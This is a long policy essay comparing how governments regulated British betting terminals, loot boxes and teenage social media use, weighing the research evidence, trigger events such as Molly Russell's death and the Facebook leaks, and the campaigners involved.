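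The data had one serious gap because the server recorded sessions but not who was playing. *People who play machines in bookmakers* (Wardle, 2016) linked the betting records of loyalty-card holders to a survey of 4,001 of them. Problem gamblers lost an average of about £450 each over the period, compared with about £340 for other players. Those with higher problem-gambling scores also bet the maximum more often. The difference in losses was smaller than Wardle had expected, probably because loyalty-card holders are nearly all frequent gamblers. Card holders also accounted for only about a tenth of machine play, so the study provides little evidence about the other nine-tenths.

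Another study for the Responsible Gambling Trust (2016) found more problem gambling among people who lived near clusters of bookmakers. The Trust warned that the clusters might not be the cause. Bookmakers may simply open shops where they expect customers.

The best evidence available on lower stakes was discouraging. It came from the £50 rule of 2015, the nearest thing to an experiment, which Forrest and McHale (2017) evaluated with weekly machine data in *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*. Bets above £50 fell sharply, but bets just under £50 rose by almost the same total amount, and long sessions became more common. Forrest and McHale doubted that the rule had reduced harm, though they had no comparison group and many of the figures had been rising or falling before the rule began. They also thought a lower limit might work differently because it would affect other players.

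Ministers' advisers were cautious too. The Responsible Gambling Strategy Board, the regulator's expert panel, was not convinced that a stake cut would necessarily reduce harm much, according to CMS Law-Now's *Terminal decline FOBTs final fate still to be decided* (2017). In its *Advice related to gaming machines and social responsibility measures* (2018), the Gambling Commission recommended a maximum stake of £2 for slot games on the terminals and £30 or less for roulette. It also said that a stake cut alone would not protect vulnerable people well enough.

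Crouch chose a £2 maximum stake for every game. She reasoned that a lower stake would prevent large losses in a single session, which she called "our best proxy for harm". Of the 170,000 roulette sessions in which players had lost more than £1,000, none had an average stake of £2 or less, but some had average stakes of £5 or £10. At £2 a spin, a roulette player can stake only £360 an hour and would have to lose every spin for nearly three hours to lose £1,000.

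This argument was good for roulette but weaker for gamblers overall, because they could switch to the terminals' £2 slot games. Those games allowed a spin every 2.5 seconds, so a player could stake £2,880 an hour, eight times as much as on £2 roulette.

### Problem gamblers' share of the losses

Australia had examined much earlier how much of the gambling industry's income came from people with a gambling problem. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, drew on three national surveys for its 1999 report, *Australia's Gambling Industries*. The report found that problem gamblers were 2.1% of adults but accounted for about a third of all gambling losses. They lost around $12,000 a year each, against less than $650 for other gamblers. The commission estimated their share of gaming machine losses at about 42%.

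The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010) estimated that problem gamblers accounted for around 40% of spending on gaming machines, but stressed that survey results varied. In Britain, *What proportion of gambling is problem gambling?* (Orford, Wardle and Griffiths, 2013) used a 2010 survey to make similar estimates for 15 kinds of gambling. The highest were between 20% and 30%.

| Estimate | Problem gamblers among players | Their share of losses |
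|---|---|---|
| Australia, all gambling, 1999 | 15% of regular players, lotteries excluded | About 33% |
| Australia, machines, 2010 | About 15% of weekly players | About 40% |
| Britain, betting-shop machines, 2010 survey | 9.3% | About 21% |
| Britain, loyalty-card holders, 2013–14 | 23% | 26% |

These shares are hard to compare. The first three rely on what people told interviewers they spent, which gamblers often get wrong. The last uses bookmakers' records, but only for keen customers. The shares are also partly circular, because the tests for problem gambling ask about betting too much. People who score above the threshold will nearly always have lost more than others, whatever the cause.

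The share of losses is still useful, because a regulator deciding whether to limit a machine may not need to know how its customers got into trouble. If two-fifths of the takings come from people in trouble, any measure that reduces their losses will cost the industry a lot of money, so the industry's opposition is little evidence that the measure is bad.

The 2010 inquiry also set an unusually clear standard of proof. It estimated the social cost of problem gambling to be at least $4.7 billion a year, and reasoned that even a policy with modest effects would often be worthwhile. It recommended a bet limit of about $1, down from $5 to $10, to be phased in fully over six years. The $1 limit never became the national rule. Australia had better estimates in 2010 than Britain had eight years later, but did less in response.

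### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Belgium's regulator had no large survey to rely on when it acted in April 2018. It did not need one, because Belgian law defines a game of chance by four elements: a game, a stake, a possible win or loss, and chance. None of these requires anyone to have been harmed, so the regulator only had to examine the games, which takes much less time than following players for several years.

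The first large survey came out that November. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, questioned 7,422 gamers recruited online. People with worse gambling problems spent more on loot boxes, and the relationship accounted for about 5% of the variation. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* found nearly the same result in a smaller sample, and many later surveys also found the link. Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the landscape of illegal advertising of loot boxes in Belgium*, describe it as consistent, citing Garea and colleagues' (2021) meta-analysis of earlier studies, which put the correlation at about 0.26.

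A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's gambling score could be predicted exactly from their spending, and 0 would mean that spending was no help in predicting it. At 0.26, the two measures share about 7% of their variation (0.26 squared). If both followed a normal curve, 58% of people with above-average spending would also have above-average gambling scores, compared with 42% of everyone else. That difference is real, but spending is a poor way to identify individuals with a problem.

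Real spending is far from normally distributed, so the average correlation can hide what happens among the heaviest buyers. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close and colleagues, 2021) found that about 5% of buyers provided half of all loot-box revenue, and that roughly a third of that group were problem gamblers. The survey samples were self-selected, so the exact shares may be off. But the pattern resembles that of gaming machines and probably matters more to a regulator than the 7% figure.

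None of this shows why loot box spending and gambling problems go together. Loot boxes may lead people into gambling, people with a gambling problem may find loot boxes attractive, or impulsive people may be prone to both. Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to take up gambling. This makes the first explanation more likely, though impulsiveness could still produce the same result. The second explanation would also be troubling, because game companies would be earning money from people who are already addicted, some of them children.

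In July 2022, the British government said research had found an association between loot boxes and harm but had not established whether one caused the other, and it declined to change the law. Four years earlier, the same department had cut the maximum stake on betting terminals to £2 without establishing that the terminals caused harm. One difference is that ministers already had the power to lower the stake. The £2 limit also had an obvious effect on the size of losses, but a monthly spending cap would have limited loot-box losses just as directly. The lack of causal proof does not explain the different decisions without also explaining why ministers required it for loot boxes but not for terminals.

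### Teenagers, social media and mental health

Rates of depression and self-harm among American teenagers began to climb in the early 2010s, especially among girls. The psychologist Jean Twenge pointed out that smartphones and social media had spread among teenagers at about the same time. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, made the fullest case that phones were harming children in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argued that rates rose similarly in several English-speaking countries within a few years, and that rival explanations, such as the financial crisis, fit the timing badly. In his account, phones take time from sleep and play with friends, break up children's attention and create habits they can't easily control.

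Trends over time are weak evidence of cause because many things change at the same time, including how hospitals and doctors record illness. In *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, Corredor-Waldron and Currie traced much of the rise in suicide-related visits at New Jersey hospitals to new screening advice and a new coding system. Changes in recording can't fully explain the trend in teen mental health, since American teenagers also reported more symptoms in anonymous surveys and more of them died by suicide.

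The dispute then moved to surveys of individual teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed three datasets covering 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, for example by choosing different questions or controls, and can pick the one that gives the answer they like. Orben and Przybylski ran as many of these analyses as they could and examined the full range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. They noted that eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being.

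Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of analysis and argued that the earlier study had hidden the effect by mixing girls with boys and social media with television. When they looked only at girls and social media, the correlation was much larger. Haidt usually puts it between 0.15 and 0.20, which is still below the figure for loot boxes and problem gambling. Most of the disagreement about the numbers is therefore about which teenagers and activities to count, and Haidt's choice seems better for a law about social media.

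Neither correlation does much to establish cause. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that years of research had found small or mixed associations, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or differently. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben and colleagues, 2022) found some support for causation in both directions. Among girls of 11 to 13 and boys of 14 and 15, heavier use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use.

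### Natural and deliberate experiments

The best causal evidence came from Facebook's gradual spread across colleges. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges over the next two and a half years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched those dates to a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet. This comparison would cancel out any cause that affected all students alike, such as a recession.

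Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. The average student would hardly notice a shift of that size, but if symptoms follow a normal curve, it would raise the share of students above a clinical cut-off from, say, 10% to about 11.6%, or nearly a sixth more students. There were also signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

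This study provides strong causal evidence, but it is hard to apply to a law about children. The students were mostly adults, and they used Facebook on computers, largely before it had a news feed. The results can't show whether today's apps are worse because companies have spent 20 years tuning them, or whether a 13-year-old responds differently from a student of 20.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users gained about an hour a day and reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile.

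In 2024 Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and mental health and found an average effect of almost the same size. He could not distinguish it statistically from zero and concluded that the experiments did not show harm. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed breaks from social media of a day or so, when people may miss their phones, with breaks of several weeks, which tended to help. Their objection is reasonable, although grouping studies after seeing the results makes it easier to find the pattern one expects.

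Haidt also argues that such experiments miss the main harm. A girl who gives up Instagram alone loses touch with friends who are still on it, whereas if they all left, she might see more of them in person. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found some support for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. American students wanted payment to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, but on average they would have paid to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. The Facebook study is also relevant because whole colleges received the site at once. The effect it measured was no larger than that of deactivating individual accounts, but students used Facebook less in 2005 than people did in 2018, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

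The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review of the research, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, in 2023. It found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population, but that some uses could harm some young people and help others. Australia passed its ban eleven months later, after more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter against it.

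Research since then has not settled the disagreement. In 2025, Allcott and colleagues published the largest deactivation experiment so far, with about 35,000 participants. Six weeks without Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and six weeks without Instagram by 0.041, with larger gains for young women on Instagram. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children and compared each child with his or her own average. When children's social media use rose, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. At the turn of 2026, a University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng, which had followed some 25,000 pupils in the north of England over three school years, reported no sign that time on social media led to later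 anxiety or depression.

Total screen time may be the wrong measure of harm. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors*, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children and found that total screen time did not predict suicidal behaviour. Children whose use became increasingly compulsive, meaning they felt distressed without it or couldn't cut down, had about twice the risk of those whose compulsive use stayed low. This finding is more relevant to worries about engagement-optimized design than an average over all users, though the link may also arise because distressed children develop compulsive habits.

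### The standards governments applied

| Decision | Best evidence at the time | Size of effect or association | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium applies gambling law to loot boxes, 2018 | Examination of the games | None measured | Whether players suffer harm |
| Britain cuts terminal stakes, 2018 | Surveys and machine records | 11.5% of players were problem gamblers | Whether the machine or the player explains it |
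| Britain leaves loot boxes alone, 2022 | Many surveys and a meta-analysis | Correlation of about 0.26 | Direction of cause |
| Australia bars under-16s from social media, 2024 | Surveys, Facebook's arrival at colleges, deactivation experiments | Correlations up to about 0.20; effects of about 0.09 standard deviations | Hardly any experiments on children |

None of the three decisions to regulate came after scientists had agreed, although people on both sides of these debates often assume that governments act that way. Belgium acted before the research existed, Britain chose the strictest option within its regulator's advice, and Australia acted while experts were still openly disagreeing. The evidence on cause was best for social media, the only product with both a good natural experiment and large randomized ones, yet experts disagreed most loudly about it. In 2025, Capraro and colleagues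 asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims about phones and teenagers. Those who took part agreed mostly about correlations and thought the evidence for particular policies was still preliminary.

The claim better explains why governments did not act. British ministers called for more research when they left the terminals' maximum stake at £100 in 2013, and they cited the lack of causal proof when they chose not to regulate loot boxes in 2022. But a government that asks for more evidence may not be ready to follow it. The research that followed the 2013 review was mixed, and ministers cut the stake anyway. Australia's proposed $1 limit failed even though two national inquiries had reached similar conclusions about the scale of the harm.

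Governments can be right to act without proof. How much proof a rule needs should depend on what people would lose if the harm turned out to be small, as the Productivity Commission's reasoning implied. A £2 limit on roulette stakes takes little from someone who bets for fun, so fairly weak evidence might justify it. A social media ban takes something from every child under 16, including lonely children who have found friends there. The argument that governments overreact is strongest for the ban, since the measured effects were small and came almost entirely from studies of adults. Those who disagree can reply that parents and schools were already trying weaker measures without much success, and that a trial on children would take years.

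### Data in company hands

Some of these gaps existed because companies held the data that could have filled them. The betting terminals are the clearest case. Once the bookmakers cooperated, researchers produced their first studies in ten months, so the difficulty of the work does not explain most of the 15-year wait. By 2017 the regulator had a much larger dataset, which the Gambling Commission's *Government's consultation on proposals for changes to Gaming Machines* (2017) describes as 22 billion "sessions" over two years, though a number that large more likely counts single bets. The argument continued even with this data, because the machines could not identify players and anonymous data could not show whether someone who lost £1,000 one day came back the next.

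Most researchers have had to rely on players' memories of what they spent on loot boxes, although game companies have exact records for each account. The British government recognised the problem in 2022 and promised to help academics get better data, but the framework it published in 2023 left companies free to decide what to share.

Social media researchers also had trouble measuring time spent. Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared people's own estimates of their digital media use with logs from their devices, and found a correlation of only 0.38. If the errors are random, they would multiply the true correlation by 0.38, so a true correlation of 0.16 would appear as the 0.06 that Orben and Przybylski found. But the errors may not be random. Unhappy teenagers might overestimate their use, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Orben and Przybylski also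 tried time diaries, which are more reliable than memory, and still found little association.

The platforms had data that outside researchers lacked. They logged every minute of use and constantly ran experiments on their users, and documents leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook had also asked teenagers how its apps made them feel. Outside researchers depended on the company to share its data. In 2018 Facebook promised academics a large dataset for research on elections, but in 2021 it had to apologise because the data left out about half of its American users. Facebook had reason to be careful, since a researcher had passed millions of users' details to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica a few years before, but privacy can't explain why it also withheld its own averages and test results.

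Research that depended on a company's cooperation could also be slow. Allcott and colleagues ran their large deactivation experiment with Meta's help in autumn 2020, but the results on emotional state came out in 2025, after Australia had passed its law. The EU no longer relies on voluntary cooperation. Since October 2025, 15 years after Instagram launched, approved researchers have been able to use the Digital Services Act to request internal data from the largest platforms to study the risks they pose, including to minors.

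## The events that put each product on the political agenda

Governments acted without waiting for scientists to agree, and the usual explanation for their timing is a triggering event. Belgium investigated loot boxes after players revolted against a *Star Wars* game, and Australia barred under-16s from social media after a state premier's wife read a book. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, because they leave out existing laws, draft laws and upcoming elections.

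### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of political timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, he divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to see as needing a remedy. The policy stream contains the proposals that officials, academics and campaigners work on, and the politics stream contains elections, the public mood and who holds office. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that Kingdon built on an older theory of organizations, the "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and chances to decide exist separately and combine unpredictably.

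A policy window is the short period when the three streams can meet, and most windows close without major change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so somebody usually needs to have one ready.

According to this theory, a scandal or a death supplies only the problem. It should lead quickly to a rule where a proposal and willing politicians already exist, and to very little elsewhere. The theory is hard to test, though, because anyone looking back at a law can find a problem, a proposal and some political will. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply it superficially. A better test is to follow the same event in several countries.

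### Star Wars Battlefront II

Electronic Arts was due to release *Star Wars Battlefront II* on 17 November 2017. In the version some players tried early, they could buy crates of random items with real money, and some of the items gave them an advantage over other players. They could also earn crates by playing, but more slowly. Players were furious that people could pay for an advantage in a game that already cost about €60. Huddleston (2017), in *‘Star Wars Battlefront II’ Developer Caves on In-Game Purchases Amid Gamer Outcry*, reported that the company turned off all in-game purchases the night before the release.

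This is a good example of society correcting itself without a regulator. Customers complained, and the company removed the feature within days. But they were complaining about fairness in one game, and many other games kept selling loot boxes.

Officials took up a different complaint, that loot boxes were gambling and children were buying them. The European and American age-rating bodies and the British government had already said they were not gambling, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Belgian Gambling Commission targets EA and Blizzard over loot boxes*. Belgium and the Netherlands now opened inquiries, and a Hawaii state legislator called the game a "Star Wars-themed online casino" and promised a law. Belgium's justice minister, Koen Geens, had asked for his country's inquiry because of the controversy, according to *Belgium Classifies Loot Boxes As Illegal* (Kato, 2018). Its finding came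 out on 25 April 2018.

Belgium took about five months to respond, and could move that fast because it already had nearly everything it needed. The regulator's analysis, *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018), applied a 1999 law under which a game can count as a game of chance even if chance is only a secondary element. Legislators had chosen that wording to end old arguments about games of skill. The regulator had also already acted against *Game of War*, a video game that contained a casino. Companies that kept selling loot boxes risked fines of up to €800,000, and their managers risked up to five years in prison, with double penalties if the victim was a minor.

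The finding did not cover *Battlefront II*, because players could no longer pay for its crates. It applied to three other games whose customers had not revolted. The finding was open to challenge. The regulator held that the chance of losing a stake was enough to make a game gambling, but the law firm CMS notes that earlier court decisions had also required a chance of winning something.

The same revolt led to much less elsewhere. Hawaii's bills failed in 2018, and nine years after the revolt Britain still has no law aimed at loot boxes. The revolt explains why so many governments looked at loot boxes in the same few months, but not why they reached different results.

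### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, ended her life in November 2017 after viewing suicide and self-harm material online. Her death had no effect on policy at first, because hardly anyone outside her family knew what she had been looking at. Her father, Ian, told the story publicly in January 2019. That April the UK government proposed a legal duty of care for online platforms and a regulator to enforce it. Ministers had already published a first set of internet safety proposals in October 2017, the month before she died.

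The inquest did not finish until September 2022. Babbs, who runs the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, writes that the platforms prolonged it unnecessarily by resisting handing over Molly's data, and that companies had avoided disclosure altogether in some earlier inquests. The records showed that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the months before her death. According to the Good Law Project, 2,100 of them, about one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

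The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had harmed herself while depressed, and did not record a suicide. He found that posts she had seen online had contributed "in a more than minimal way", according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022). Walker could reach a firm conclusion while researchers still disagreed because he had to explain one death, with Molly's own records to hand, whereas they were arguing about averages over thousands of teenagers. His conclusion did not show how common such cases were.

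In October 2022 the coroner wrote to the government and four companies. He recommended that ministers consider an independent regulator and new legislation (Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action*, 2022). He also suggested separate platforms for children and adults and a review of the sites' algorithms (BBC's *Molly Russell*). Much of this was already in the Online Safety Bill. The charity that Molly Russell's family founded wanted Parliament to pass the bill at once and improve it later, saying "it doesn't have to be perfect" (Molly Rose Foundation's *Senior Coroner Andrew Walker Issues His Report To Prevent Future Deaths*).

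The bill became law in October 2023. Its child-safety duties took effect in July 2025, two years and ten months after the coroner's finding and seven years and eight months after the death. The finding may have affected the law's content more than its speed. The bill had stalled during a change of prime minister in 2022, and when it returned that December, ministers had dropped its duties on legal material harmful to adults but kept those protecting children. Dropping the child-safety duties would have been very hard by then, although there is no sign that ministers wanted to.

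### The Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. In Facebook's own research, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse (Michigan Public, 2021). In one of the studies, 17% of teenage girls said Instagram made eating disorders worse and 13.5% said it made suicidal thoughts worse, according to KQED's *Repeatedly misled the public*.

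Facebook's research was no better as science than the academic surveys, because the girls were giving their own opinion about what had caused their troubles. Facebook replied that, on most problems, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The documents mattered politically because the company had known about these answers while playing down the harm in public.

A Senate subcommittee questioned Facebook's head of safety on 30 September and Haugen on 5 October. Facebook had already paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February. The bill would give platforms a duty of care to prevent their design from contributing to certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never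 voted on it.

The House and Senate still disagreed in 2026. In June the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved the senators' version in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. More than five years after Haugen testified, the documents she disclosed have helped people suing Meta (formerly Facebook) but have not led to a federal statute.

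In Europe, a bill was already under negotiation when the same documents came out. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and Haugen spoke to a committee of the European Parliament in November 2021. Over the next few months the Parliament pressed for a ban on showing minors advertising based on profiling, which was not in the original proposal. The ban has applied in full since February 2024, two years and four months after her Senate testimony. The EU would very probably have passed the act without her, and some members of the Parliament had wanted tighter limits on advertising before she spoke, so at most she strengthened the bill.

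### The Anxious Generation

Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, whose science other researchers dispute, came out in March 2024. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, says his wife finished it one night and told him "You better do something about this!" (CBS News' *Australia's new social media ban for kids*). In May he asked Robert French, a former chief justice, to work out how a state could set an age limit for social media. French delivered a 276-page report, and in September Malinauskas announced a ban for under-14s. The next day the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a national law by the end of the year. Kaye (2024) gives this account and credits the book with ending a stalemate.

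Parliament passed the law in late November, eight months after the book appeared, and the age limit of 16 took effect just over a year later. Less than 21 months passed between the book's publication and the age limit taking effect, compared with almost eight years between Molly Russell's death and the British duties.

Kaye's own chronology includes several other causes. In March Meta said it would stop paying news publishers for content, which helped prompt a federal inquiry into social media. In April the platform X fought the online safety regulator over footage of a knife attack. In May News Corp, the country's largest newspaper publisher and one of those that would lose Meta's payments, began campaigning for a ban. Its papers ran interviews with bereaved parents for months. The radio presenter Michael Wipfli ran a separate campaign, "36 Months", to raise the minimum age to 16. In June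 the opposition leader promised an age limit of 16.

An election was due by May 2025, and *Australia's Online Safety Populism* (Hawkins, 2024) describes the law as part of a "pre-election showdown with big tech". Support for a ban rose from 61% in August to 77% in November. The demand for action predated the book. *Digital policy as problem space* (University of Sydney) examined 22 surveys from 2019 to 2024 and found that people wanted governments to "do something" about social media and young people.

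The book probably had more influence on what the government did than on whether it acted. The proposal with the most official support in 2024 was a duty of care like Britain's. The Policymaker's *The policy cycle propelled social media age restrictions* (2026) notes that both the parliamentary inquiry's interim report and a separate review of online safety law recommended one. The inquiry's final report, published three days before the government introduced the bill, did not recommend a ban. Haidt had recommended an age limit, which was much easier to explain to parents than a duty of care.

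Australia was able to pass its age limit before it was ready to enforce it. France and Florida had already passed similar laws, though with exceptions for parental permission, and Australia had a regulator to run the scheme. Yet the public had only 36 hours to comment on the draft. The government decided in July 2025 that YouTube would be covered, and the results of the trial of age-checking technology came out in August, four months before the law took effect. Kingdon's theory doesn't specify how complete a proposal has to be, but Australia was able to pass a fairly rough one.

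### The four events compared

| Event | Binding rule that followed | Time | Already prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battlefront II* revolt, November 2017 | Belgium applies its gambling law, April 2018 | 5 months | Broad 1999 law and an earlier case |
| | Britain: none | 9+ years | Gambling law that ministers thought did not apply |
| Molly Russell's death, November 2017 | British child-safety duties, July 2025 | 7 years 8 months | First proposals, a month old |
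| Coroner's finding, September 2022 | The same duties | 2 years 10 months | Bill in Parliament |
| Haugen's testimony, October 2021 | EU limit on advertising to minors, February 2024 | 2 years 4 months | Draft law |
| | US federal law: none | 5+ years | No bill that both chambers would accept |
| *The Anxious Generation*, March 2024 | Australian minimum age, December 2025 | Under 21 months | Foreign laws, an existing regulator |

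The country that responded fastest did not need a new law. The table has too few cases to show how much each kind of preparation matters, but in both events that reached more than one government, the government with a usable law or a draft acted years before the one without either.

### Events that changed little

British newspapers called fixed-odds betting terminals the "crack cocaine of gambling" for years while the maximum stake stayed at £100. Campaigners were disappointed several times. Before one policy announcement they heard rumours of a cut to £50, and afterwards they accused ministers of dithering (Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *Government ignores evidence and dithers on FOBTs*). Individual victims also came forward, including Tony Franklin, whom The Conversation's *Fixed-odds betting terminal cap must be just the start of gambling regulation* names among those who had "suffered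 terribly".

No single event explains why ministers decided in 2018 to cut the stake. In *Masked Morality*, Donoughue (2024) credits a minister who disliked gambling and a well-funded campaign by a competitor of the bookmakers. He has advised the gambling industry for 30 years and thinks the cut was a mistake, so he has reason to prefer that explanation to one about harm. But it fits the timing, because the terminals and the complaints about them had changed much less than the politics. One event did affect when the cut took effect. In November 2018 the minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned because the government planned to delay the cut until October 2019, and within two weeks the government had brought the date forward to April.

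Hearings in the US Congress have been even less productive than the British press campaigns. In January 2024, at another Senate hearing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised to parents whose children had died or been harmed, but no statute on platform design followed. In February 2026 campaigners in Los Angeles displayed giant smartphones with pictures of 50 dead children (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). That November, senators heard from survivors of sexual exploitation on the gaming platform Roblox. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that they hoped to attach one bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Their bill would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. This aim is much narrower than changing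 how feeds hold attention, and it has fewer opponents.

Hearings are useful for collecting testimony and embarrassing companies into small concessions, but a senator can hold one without reaching any agreement with the House.

### Whether triggers cause action

People pick out trigger events after a law has passed, which makes triggers look more powerful than they are. A fair test would list the events first, then count how often governments acted on them.

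*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether governments in 85 countries prepared better after floods, storms and other natural disasters. The governments had scored their own progress on 22 kinds of preparation, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011 did not improve their scores more by 2011–2015 than other countries did. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

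About three-quarters of all the countries reported improvement, so someone who studied only those with severe disasters would usually have found better policies a few years later and could easily have credited the disasters. The same mistake is possible with social media, because many governments were tightening their rules in the early 2020s regardless of what had happened in their countries.

The study is limited as evidence about consumer products. It relies on governments' ratings of themselves, and a flood doesn't involve a company that hid what it knew. Disasters could also have changed policy in a few of the 85 countries without this showing in the average. Still, the study makes the simple claim that shocks produce reform hard to believe.

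Belgium is the clearest case of an event causing regulatory action, because the minister requested the inquiry in response to the revolt over *Battlefront II*, and the regulator's report cites the revolt as the reason. Without it, Belgium might well have examined loot boxes eventually, but there is little reason to think it would have done so by April 2018. The evidence for causation is weaker in the other three cases. British ministers were already working on online safety, the EU already had a draft, and Australian politicians had an election coming and a popular cause. In all three, the event seems to have changed the timing or wording of a rule that was fairly likely anyway.

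### Victims and documents

Some harms are much more likely than others to produce an event that draws political attention. When a child dies, the public can learn the child's name and the date of the death, and the family may campaign for years. In Britain the death also leads to an inquest, where a coroner can demand records that no researcher could get. Molly Russell's account held a list of what she had seen. An inquest into the death of someone who played betting terminals would usually find no such list, because the machines recorded bets but not who made them.

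Small harms to many people rarely have an identifiable victim. If Facebook's arrival at American colleges made a few more students in every hundred depressed, nobody could say which ones would otherwise have been well, so none of them could tell a senator that Facebook was the cause. The same is true of lost sleep and slowly mounting gambling debts. Adults who lose money also get less sympathy than children, because many people think those adults chose to play.

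A document can make up for the lack of a victim because it shifts the argument from whether the product did harm to what the company knew. The document doesn't have to be leaked. Naessens used a published patent in which the game company Activision described matching players against opponents who owned an item the players wanted, to get them to buy it. Chatbots store their conversations as text, and families have already used these records after deaths linked to chatbots. Internal research is a less dependable source because employees can leak it only if the company has chosen to study the harm, for example by asking users how they feel.

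## Who campaigned for regulation and who resisted it

A scandal or a death helps only campaigners who are organised enough to use it. In Britain, a retired inventor of casino games, the owners of amusement arcades and a London borough council were among those who campaigned successfully against betting terminals. In Australia, an independent MP supported by churches and two national inquiries got the prime minister to sign a promise to regulate poker machines, but the campaign failed.

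### Two theories of who wins

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five bookmakers £100 million each and save a million gamblers £500 each. The totals are equal, but every bookmaker will hire lobbyists, while a gambler who stays at home still gets the £500 if others campaign for the rule. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or dispersed. Where a few firms bear the costs and the public benefits, he expected a rule to pass only if some energetic person takes up the cause of people who aren't organised. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* labels this entrepreneurial politics.

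Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described another way campaigners can win in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists had moral reasons for wanting laws against selling alcohol, and bootleggers wanted the same laws because they sold it illegally. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on getting it passed. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory", but it yields the testable prediction that moral campaigners will do best when some business stands to profit from the rule they want.

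### The campaign against betting terminals

The British campaign began with complaints about betting shops. Around 2010, Labour MPs such as David Lammy and Harriet Harman objected that bookmakers were crowding into poor high streets. Donoughue replies that the number of shops had hardly grown. Bookmakers had moved from side streets into premises that banks were leaving, without needing planning permission. But the terminals gave them a reason to open shops close together, because each shop was allowed only four. Stephen Timms, the MP for East Ham in London, counted 14 betting shops on and around one street.

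The clusters of betting shops made a private harm visible to people who never gambled, and gave local councils a reason to act. Under the Gambling Act 2005, councils could not refuse a licence on the grounds that an area already had enough betting shops. Newham, which includes East Ham, tried to refuse one on other grounds in 2013 and lost in court to Paddy Power. In 2014 Newham asked the government to cut the maximum stake to £2, with the support of 93 councils run by all the main parties. Ministers rejected the request in July 2015, but the councils had staff, legal powers and a continuing grievance, which scattered gamblers lacked.

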